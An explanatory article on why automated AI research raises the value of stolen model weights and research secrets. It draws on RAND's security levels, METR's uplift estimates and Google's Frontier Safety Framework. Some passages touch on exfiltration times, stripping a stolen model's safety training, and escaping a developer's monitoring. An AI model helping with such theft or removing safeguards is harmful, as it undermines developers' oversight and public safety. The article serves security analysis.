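# Espionage against AI laboratories: how automated research raises the value of model weights and research secrets

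## What is there to steal in an AI laboratory?

Espionage against AI laboratories is the theft of models and research methods from the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Foreign intelligence services, rival companies, criminals and the laboratories' own employees could all have reasons to attempt it. The main targets would be a finished model's weights, the file of numbers that holds its abilities, and the laboratory's unpublished knowledge of how to make its models. Both are commercially valuable, and their value may rise steeply as AI systems do more of the work of AI research, because someone who steals such a system gains a research workforce as well as a product.

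### How a laboratory makes a model

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), traces modern AI capabilities largely to compute, data and algorithms. Compute is processing power, which comes from halls full of specialised chips. Data are the texts, images and recordings from which a model learns, and algorithms are the procedures that turn chips and data into a working model. A spy cannot copy chips. Data are easier to steal, but an earlier RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), pointed out that developers take much of theirs from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a laboratory has less exclusive control over it. That leaves the algorithms and the model itself as targets.

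The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect, clean and sort the data. In pre-training, they feed billions or trillions of examples to a neural network, a program that passes information through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. When the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Pre-training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, which needs less compute but considerable human labour, developers refine the model on selected examples and reward it for good answers. Finally, they build a product around it, with a chat window, filters against harmful requests, and scaffolding, the software that lets a model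 plan and use tools over many steps. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A laboratory that has trained a model has the weight file, the code that trained the model and the code that runs it, the records of its experiments, including the failures, and whatever its researchers know. DeepSeek's spending gives some indication of what it costs to develop the knowledge beyond the weights. The company put the compute for the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial experiments. Analysts have estimated its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The hardware served other purposes too, so the difference is a very rough measure of what it costs to find a good method. But a thief who obtains the method can skip much of that search.

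### The weight file

RAND singled out model weights for protection in 2024 because they combine everything expensive that went into training. A rival needs chips, data and methods to reproduce the weights, but a thief who copies them needs only enough computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections), which the thief might work out from the structure of the file. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and estimated that the compute for running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

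In July 2026, for example, Moonshot AI released the weights of its newest model for anyone to download. The accompanying description, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, which is about four and a half bits per parameter and fits on one portable hard drive. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a program for running large models, the easiest way to start the model is with a single command on eight high-end NVIDIA or AMD chips. Pre-training occupies tens of thousands of chips, and this difference explains most of the appeal of stealing weights.

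Stolen weights would be a little harder to run than Kimi K3, which came with documentation and with software that the vLLM developers had adapted to its architecture. A thief who had only the weights might have to write that software first. Eight chips also run only one installation, so a government that wanted thousands of copies at work would need far more chips.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Customers of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, where the company can monitor them, refuse them or close the account. It has no such control over a copy on the thief's own machines. The thief can also train the copy further, and *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post by Banerjee that he admits was hasty, lists removing a model's safety training among the reasons for theft.

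Weights reveal much less about how to build the next model. Banerjee thinks they reveal the architecture "but not much else", unless the model has learned from the company's internal documents, in which case a thief could ask it about them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. But weights are the result of training and do not include a record of which data the developers chose, the order in which they used the data, or what they tried and gave up.

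The size of a weights file helps the defender somewhat. In a 2024 study, RAND expected files of several terabytes to make exfiltration, the movement of protected data out of the systems meant to hold it, easier to notice or prevent. Copying Kimi K3's weights out of a building at one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read the file, because they can use the model through an interface that doesn't reveal the weights. A laboratory can therefore keep the weights in a few places and guard those.

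### Research secrets

An algorithmic insight, or research secret, is an unpublished technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include both the idea and its implementation in this definition, but exclude weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public. They sort insights by the point at which developers apply them.

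Training insights concern what developers train and how. One example is the finding that, for a given amount of compute, developers had in some cases been making their models too large and training them on too little data. Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people judge a model's answers, and further training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. With speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which takes less time than having the large model produce each word itself. All of these insights are now public, but they show what kind of thing a current secret would be.

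Some valuable secrets are small. The finding about compute and data, for example, fits into one sentence. Experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 said that something as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most leading models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Others are large, such as a complete training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a laboratory cannot count on its most valuable insights being hard to steal.

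A laboratory cannot lock its research secrets in one place. The same training recipe may exist in code on a developer's machine, in internal documentation, in slides for management and in the memories of a dozen people. Researchers need the recipe to do their jobs, whereas they can use a model without opening the weight file. RAND's 2026 study therefore makes compartmentalization central to protection, with the laboratory dividing its information so that each person or system has access only to what the work requires.

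Researchers measure the value of better methods in effective compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines the idea by comparing an older model with a newer, stronger one. The gain in effective compute is the factor by which the older model's developers would have had to increase their compute to match the newer model with the algorithms available to them at the time, given about three months to adapt to the larger scale. If a secret method halves the compute needed for a given result, a thief who owns 10,000 chips and adopts the method can train a model that would otherwise have taken 20,000 chips, or twice the time.

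Gains of this size are common in the field. According to evidence cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a reduction by a factor of nearly three each year. This figure covers the whole field's progress, including published methods, so it does not measure how large a lead any one laboratory's secrets give it.

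That lead is also temporary. An insight can keep its value for weeks or for years, but rivals may discover it independently or something better may replace it. Some insights become clear to competitors when a product is released. The release of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, showed everyone that the approach was worth pursuing. But a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace in the product, so a competitor who wants it has to rediscover it or steal it.

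Stolen weights are therefore useful at once, even to someone who could never have trained the model, while an insight is useful to someone who already trains models and can improve every later one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary who obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors described it in public. The adversary would have had no model to run, but could have made any language model it trained afterwards much more usable. Without chips, data and capable engineers, it could have done little with the method except sell it. They conclude that, for a well-equipped rival, certain insights may be worth more in some respects than any single model.

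### Models that do research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, from writing code to choosing experiments. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University that held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025, some observers see the growing use of AI inside the leading companies as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps with a rapid acceleration of AI capabilities. Others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

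Research uplift is the factor by which access to a model speeds up an organisation's AI progress. In a scenario that METR gave forecasters in 2025, progress that used to take a year takes four months; if access to a model were the only cause, its uplift would be 3. Kwa (2026), a note giving one METR researcher's own opinion, uses the narrower term researcher uplift for the increase in a single researcher's total effective output. The two can differ widely. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so a tool that multiplies code output increases research output by a smaller factor, and colleagues who each get more done must still share the same chips for their experiments.

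An internal model is one that a laboratory uses itself but has not released. It may still be in testing, or the company may never intend to sell it. The distinction matters to a thief because a rival can often pay to use a released model, within the limits its developer sets, but not an internal one. Banerjee gives the hypothetical case of an unreleased model that makes its owner's research five times as fast. A country that had fallen behind could steal the model, use it in its own research and perhaps overtake the leader. Banerjee adds that the theft might be worth much less without such a speedup.

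Open-weight models are at the opposite end, because anyone may download their weights. Kimi K3 is one, and it was the largest in the world at its release, according to *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026). Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source, since the licence may still restrict what users do. Moonshot AI, for example, requires a separate agreement from larger businesses that sell access to models. Once weights are public, guarding particular copies is pointless. Open-weight models also limit the value of stealing other models, because a thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best free one.

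### How strong is the attacker?

Defenses that stop an amateur hacker will not stop an intelligence service. In 2024, RAND defined five classes of attack, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5) to give laboratories and governments a common vocabulary for these differences.

| Class | Attack | People and time | Budget, up to | Goal of the matching security level |
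|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely to stop them |
| OC2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely to stop most |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3: likely to stop them |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | SL4: likely to stop most |
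| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

The figures describe a single operation, but the strongest states can run more than a hundred OC4-class operations a year. A laboratory that would probably withstand one may still be breached by the tenth. State attackers also have advantages that budget figures leave out, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications.

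Insiders, people with legitimate access who steal or leak, are hard to place on the scale because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal syndicate. RAND nevertheless placed both in OC3, reasoning that a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. A laboratory at SL2 therefore has no assurance that it can stop theft or leaks by its own staff.

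For each level, RAND drew up a benchmark listing the minimum measures a system at that level would need. It based these lists largely on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies. The experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do but much less about OC4 and OC5, so the benchmarks for the upper levels are less reliable. RAND's 2026 study keeps the same five attacker categories and adds a parallel scale for research secrets, the insight security levels ISL1 to ISL5.

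The levels describe goals. RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wants security teams to adapt them to their circumstances. A company that says it meets SL3 is judging which attackers it could probably keep out, not claiming to hold a certificate.

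## Why does automated research make stolen weights worth more?

A government is unlikely to commit a thousand specialists and several years to stealing a model unless it expects a large return. The return is modest for a model that mainly answers customers' questions, because a thief would struggle to sell those answers more cheaply than the model's owner does. A model that can do AI research is worth more to steal because the thief can use it to develop better models faster.

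### What a stolen chat model would earn

Banerjee doubts that a thief could profit from stolen weights by selling access to the model online, as its developer does. A state like Russia lacks OpenAI's chips and economies of scale, so it could not match OpenAI's prices. The thief might do better with a model that the owner has not yet released, if it offers more ability for the money than anything else on the market. But Banerjee expects the owner would then release its best model and undercut the thief.

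A public service would also expose the theft. Developers can train a model to respond in an unusual way to a secret phrase, so a company that suspected a rival of running its weights could test the rival's service with that phrase. If the test confirmed the theft, the company would probably tighten its security, and the thief might not get a second chance. However, Banerjee would not be surprised if the thief had many more chances, because security is so hard.

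The thief could instead sell the weights privately to another government. Banerjee suggests a price of $100 million or more, at least ten times the budget that RAND's scale assigns to a standard operation by a leading cyber power. He doubts the weights would sell for that much, because the buyer would face the same commercial handicaps and could perhaps download a free model that is only a couple of months behind.

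### What changes when the model does research

A thief who uses the model for research needs no customers and does not have to compete on price. The thief's engineers run the model on their own machines, where it writes code, sets up experiments and analyses the results, so they test more ideas in a month and find improvements sooner. They build those improvements into their next model, which may be better at research than the stolen one. Because the thief uses the model only internally, the original developer has no public service where it could use a secret phrase to identify the stolen model.

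A stolen chat model loses much of its commercial value when a better one appears, but a thief who uses a stolen model for research keeps whatever methods it helped discover.

Such a thief would naturally target internal models, because it cannot pay to use them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, argued that the main danger to the United States was the theft of models still in testing and of specialised models that power AI research. Chinese developers could use them to build their own next generation sooner. The strongest case on Banerjee's list, a hypothetical model with an uplift of 5, is also an internal model.

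### A worked example

A short calculation with invented numbers shows what the thief's gain depends on. Let T be the number of months until the thief would have had an equally good model anyway. Let u be the research uplift from the stolen model, and u0 the uplift from the best model the thief already has. The unit of gain is a month of normal progress, meaning what the thief's researchers would achieve in a month without AI.

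Progress gained = T × (u − u0)

In the T months before it would have caught up on its own, the thief makes T × u months of normal progress with the stolen model. Without the theft it would have made T × u0, so the gain is T × (u − u0).

Suppose T is six months. If the stolen model gives an uplift of 1.5 and the thief's own model gives 1.3, the thief gains 1.2 months of normal progress. If the stolen model gives an uplift of 3 and the thief's own gives 2, the gain is 6 months. The thief's own model in the second case is already better than the stolen model in the first, but the theft is worth five times as much because the gap between the two uplifts has grown from 0.2 to 1. Automation therefore raises the value of theft only if the uplift from the leader's models rises by more than the uplift from the thief's.

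The gain in calendar time is smaller. After six months, the thief with an uplift of 3 has made 18 months of normal progress instead of 12. Without the theft, it would by then have had an equally good model of its own and could have made up the 6-month difference in 2 months. The theft has therefore put it two calendar months ahead. In the weaker case, the head start is a little over three weeks.

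The formula is crude in several ways, some of which overstate the gain and some of which understate it. It treats the thief's own uplift as fixed for six months, although the thief's models would improve. If its uplift rose steadily from 2 to 3, the gain would be only 3 months. Engineers also need time to get an unfamiliar model working with their own code and chips. If that took two months, the thief would have only four months of use, and the gain in the original example would fall from 6 months to 4.

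Compounding pushes the other way. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gives a simple model of it, in which the research capability C of an AI system improves at a rate proportional to C itself:

dC/dt = kC, so that C(t) = C0 × e^(kt)

Here C0 is the capability at the start and k sets the speed of growth. If research uplift grew this way, doubling every year with or without the theft, the gain in the stronger case would rise only from 6 months to about 7. But the thief would also end the six months with a model whose uplift was 4.2, well above the stolen model's, so its lead would keep growing. Lermen notes that the equation assumes automated research can overcome slow experiments, finite data, limited hardware and diminishing returns to ideas. Each of these could slow the growth.

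The formula also assumes that the thief has enough chips to run the model, which may be its most doubtful assumption.

### How much research models do now

The most detailed outside evidence on uplift is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

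Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The METR team did not all agree about the doubling, and would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

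METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher at Anthropic said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI assistance they now tried far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. If AI explains 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the research uplift is about 1.7 relative to the earlier period. Researchers already had some help from AI in that period, so the uplift over research without AI would be higher.

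Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers go faster. METR's result applies to tasks with clear goals and gradable answers, and it may not carry over to choosing what to investigate.

If the stolen model gives an uplift of 1.7, the thief's own model gives 1.3 and the lag is six months, the formula gives a gain of about 2.4 months. That would be useful, but it is closer to the weaker example than to the stronger one. The thief's own uplift is the least certain of these numbers. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI tools had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a factor of 1.3 a year earlier. These are self-reports about individual work, and METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains are this large, but they suggest that a rival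 with ordinary commercial tools already has some of the benefit.

Individual productivity can rise much faster than a company's overall progress. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, Anthropic staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Kwa, at METR, instead used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

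Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why an enormous gain for each researcher can only double the rate of progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress in effective compute comes partly from better algorithms and partly from larger training runs. If the two contribute equally and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple economic model, where labour and experiment compute matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for some uncertainty in the first step, she gives a range of four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, so she estimates that roughly ten times as much labour is now needed. Cotra calls this estimate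 very uncertain, though it is close to the figure from the staff polls.

OpenAI has measured how often its AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, finish the work researchers give them. In the method described in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, an AI classifier reads the records of past sessions, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. A November follow-up with the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers changed what they delegated during those months, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half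 of tasks* (2026) points out, so better choices about which tasks to delegate may explain part of the rise.

The agents are also much better at some jobs than at others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models to users. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgment. The researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leading models, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for pre-training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

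One of OpenAI's survey questions gives a rough indication of what access to a model is worth. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up in exchange for three months of access to the most capable agents. The median answer was 40%. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that the respondents regard the agents as a substitute for a good deal of human labour.

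Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic's index weights tasks by how long they would take a human and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

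Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and when automation is a plausible cause. In August 2026 the company said that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold that serves as an early warning. On November 10, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall pace and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so the announcement is partly a forecast. A foreign intelligence service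 would still learn that Anthropic expects its next internal models to be very useful for research.

### Why Google asks for stronger security around research models

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* turns the argument about research uplift into a security recommendation. The framework covers Google DeepMind's models and defines critical capability levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if Google took no precautions. For each one, it recommends a minimum security level for the whole field. These security levels correspond to the goals of RAND's SL1 to SL5 but don't include RAND's lists of specific measures.

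Google recommends what it calls level 2+ for models that could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. This is RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. The people who would gain most from help with a biological weapon tend to have modest resources, and Google thinks they are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. States might well want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but defenders can use AI too, and society can adapt. Google judges that stronger security would sacrifice too much innovation for the risk it removed.

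AI research is the only ability for which the framework recommends stronger security. A model reaches the lower of its two thresholds, "ML R&D acceleration level 1", when developers have used the model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. Google recommends SL3 for such a model. Someone with unrestricted access to it could develop still more powerful models and other dangerous abilities faster, and Google thinks its theft could have lasting effects on society's ability to adapt to AI and govern it. The added measures may include stronger barriers to exfiltration and controls that prevent anyone from obtaining access alone.

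The framework calls for no more than SL3 at this stage, because Google expects the acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". A thief who took only the weights would get only part of the benefit, which weakens the case for security measures that would slow down Google's own researchers.

The upper threshold is "ML R&D automation level 1". A model reaches it when it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Google recommends SL4 for such a model. Anyone with the model and "adequate computational resources" might soon reach abilities far beyond those covered by the other thresholds. Google says this could be catastrophic without an effective defence against an attacker's rapidly improving AI. It accepts that SL4 may substantially hinder innovation.

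Google says these recommendations work only if the entire field adopts them, since a thief can go to the least protected company with a comparable model. Google may also accept less security if similar models are already available under weaker protection. It admits that RAND did not design its scale with automated research in mind and says it uses the scale because no better reference exists.

If Google's definition applied to Anthropic's models, METR's estimate of a doubling would arguably place them above the lower threshold, and the recommended protection would be SL3. The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic does not indicate that any model has reached the upper threshold. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

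### Does the thief have enough chips?

Stolen weights come without hardware. In Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit that studies the effects of advanced AI, called limited compute the strongest objection to the idea that automated research could set off an explosion in AI abilities. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, was more doubtful and thought that automating the research effort alone would not produce enormous progress. Both were talking about the leading laboratories, and the objection applies with more force to a thief with fewer chips.

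Running the model is already expensive. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, up from just over $600 in mid-August. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. If 500 researchers at a laboratory each used $2,400 worth a day, the total would be $1.2 million a day, or about $300 million over 250 working days. The chips and electricity presumably cost less than the list price, but a thief would still need to have the chips.

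Full automation would need many more agents. Lermen considers 10,000, each producing about a thousand tokens a second, or roughly a trillion tokens a day in total. This assumes the agents also have enough compute for their experiments. Without it, most would be waiting for results.

Cotra's model gives a way to estimate how much a shortage of chips matters. In that model, nine times as much research labour triples the rate of algorithmic progress, however many chips a laboratory has. A thief with few chips would start from a slower rate than the leader's but would still triple it. If the thief had to divert half of its experiment chips to running the stolen model, the rate would still rise by a factor of about 2.1 (the square root of 9 × 0.5) instead of 3.

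This result holds only if labour can partly replace experiments. A laboratory can use extra labour to choose experiments more carefully and to catch bugs before a costly run. But if every new idea needs a large test run and the chips are fully occupied, more labour achieves very little. OpenAI expects compute to become more important as automation removes other bottlenecks.

Supporters of the argument reply that a thief could manage with less computing power. Davidson worries that capable AI might find ways to train and run models with much less of it, easing the shortage that limits AI research. The Cipher Brief suggested that Chinese companies could distil a stolen model, using its outputs to train a smaller one that retains much of its ability and needs less computing power to run. A thief can also move chips from other work, and OpenAI's experience shows how quickly a laboratory can do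 this. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026, the computing power assigned to that class of model in one kind of training fell by 59% within a week. The increase for other models made up about 85% of the decline.

The shortage of chips therefore does more to limit who can profit from stolen weights than to remove the motive for stealing them. A large AI company or a state with its own data centres could use a stolen research model at scale. A criminal group would gain little by running the model itself but could sell the weights to such a company or state.

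### Free models a few months behind

Open-weight models reduce the gain from theft by giving the thief a better model to start with, which raises u0, and by shortening T, the time until the thief would have had an equally good model anyway. If the stolen model has an uplift of 3, the best free model today has an uplift of 2.8, and a free model will match the stolen one in two months, the theft gains 0.4 months of normal progress. A state is unlikely to risk a major diplomatic dispute for that. Distillation from released models can narrow the gap further and also requires no break-in.

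The objection is much weaker if the gap was measured with the wrong models. Comparisons between open and closed models usually use released versions, but a thief would go for the internal ones. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration is hard to see in its public models alone. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the historical rate and made a lasting change in the trend more plausible.

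The lead of internal models over public ones may also change. In 2025, most of the researchers Transformer interviewed believed that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Investors reward a visible technical lead, which discouraged companies from hiding a better model. Erdil said, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." Davidson expected the incentives to shift once internal systems drove most of the research, because a company might then gain more by keeping its best model to itself. If that happened, T would grow along with u.

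An open-weight model that stays three months behind could also fall further behind in ability as the leaders speed up, because three months at twice the old pace produce as much progress as six months did before. But the same automation may speed up the makers of open-weight models, and METR's measurements cover only Anthropic. Whether the gap in research uplift is widening is unknown, and the value of theft depends more on that than on the lag in months.

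### The laboratory around the model

As Google's caveat about workflows suggests, a stolen weight file would not include the code, experiment records and tools that the model uses in its home laboratory, or what its users have learned over months about which work to delegate to it. OpenAI reports that its agents are particularly good at fixing problems with its internal research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed, but attendance declined during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The same model would at first be less useful in a laboratory with different infrastructure.

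The u in the formula should therefore be the uplift that the model gives the thief, which may be well below what it gives its owner. For example, the owner's uplift might be 3 while the thief's own model gives 2. Over six months, the thief would gain 6 months of normal progress from the stolen model if the full difference carried over, but only 3 months if half of it did.

Some of the benefit would certainly carry over, since programmers already use released models on code that the models' developers have never seen. A well-equipped rival also has its own infrastructure, tools and experiment records, and could connect the stolen model to them or train it further on them. This would mainly delay the rival, but a thief with no serious AI laboratory would have much greater difficulty.

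Data about research itself may be harder to replace. Responding to the worry that a lack of real-world data would hold automation back, Davidson argues that AI companies have an advantage in automating their own work because they produce the most relevant training data, examples of how people do AI research. His argument also implies that a company can keep improving its research models with records that a thief of the weights does not have. The stolen copy was trained only on records from before the theft.

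Banerjee replies that an attacker who steals the weights has probably stolen many of the algorithmic secrets too. This may not always be true, because a laboratory does not keep all its methods where it keeps its weights. But if much of the speed comes from the workflow, a thief has good reason to look for the code and records around the model during the same operation.

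## Does automation raise the value of research secrets too?

The code and experiment records around a model contain some of the laboratory's methods. These would be worth stealing even if AI did no research, because a better method lets its owner train an equally good model with fewer chips. Automated research has opposing effects on the value of these secrets. A laboratory that automates its research finds more methods worth stealing, but rivals that automate theirs may discover the same methods sooner.

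### What a better method saves

RAND's estimate that better methods halve the necessary compute about every eight months comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fits an equation to test results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each model's prediction error to its size, training data and date. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 5 to 14 months, and the estimate covers only pre-training.

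If a thief steals methods that are m months ahead of its own, this rate implies:

Compute needed with the stolen methods = compute needed without them ÷ 2^(m/8)

Suppose the thief plans a training run that would occupy 30,000 chips for three months. Stolen methods four months ahead of its own would cut that to about 21,000 chips, and methods eight months ahead would cut it to 15,000. With a two-year lead, the thief would need only 3,750. It could instead use all 30,000 chips to train a model that would otherwise have required eight times as many.

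The compute saved varies widely across the confidence interval. Methods a year ahead would cut the compute by a factor of 5.3 if the halving time is 5 months, but only 1.8 if it is 14 months. Because the estimate describes the whole field, a thief saves this much only if its own methods are m months behind the stolen ones.

### Newer estimates

Later estimates range from 1.6 to about 60 times less compute each year, partly because they measure different things. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) gives the lowest estimate, which holds data and model size fixed and so leaves out much of what better data contribute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest, which tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) covers the cost of running models instead of training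 them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools one estimate for running models with three for training them.

Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, now thinks the eight-month figure is too slow. His best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though he says the guess might change from day to day. In 2025, Dario Amodei, who can see a leading laboratory's secrets as the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4 a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

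| Source | What improves | Reduction in compute per year | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Tadepalli | Pooled, mainly running models | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running models | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10 times | 3.2 times |
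| MIRI | Reaching a given level of ability | 60 times | 7.7 times |

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain such fast progress. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, it would have grown about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs are not very different. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better data, on which the leading companies now spend billions of dollars. This makes some secrets less useful to a thief, because someone who learns how a laboratory filters or generates its training data still has to produce or steal the data.

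### Do small laboratories gain as much?

The calculation with 30,000 chips assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calls such progress scale-invariant. If progress is scale-dependent, a method may save a small proportion of compute in a small run and a much larger proportion in a large one, so the same stolen document is worth more to a thief with more chips.

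Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new methods. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, a common design for earlier language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the larger training runs of 2023 gave a factor of about 350. Most of the other innovations they tested helped by less than a factor of two, whatever the scale.

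They concluded that the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale). Overall, they estimated that by 2023 methods had become about 3,360 times more efficient for developers with large budgets, but less than 100 times more efficient for those with very small ones. If the same holds for today's secrets, a thief with few chips would get much less from them than the laboratory that discovered them.

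The evidence for this is thin. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the result depends on extending the trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments did not test better data or post-training, and they included no innovations after 2023. Both big changes were public by then, so the study measures the value of good ideas at different scales and does not measure what laboratories have kept secret.

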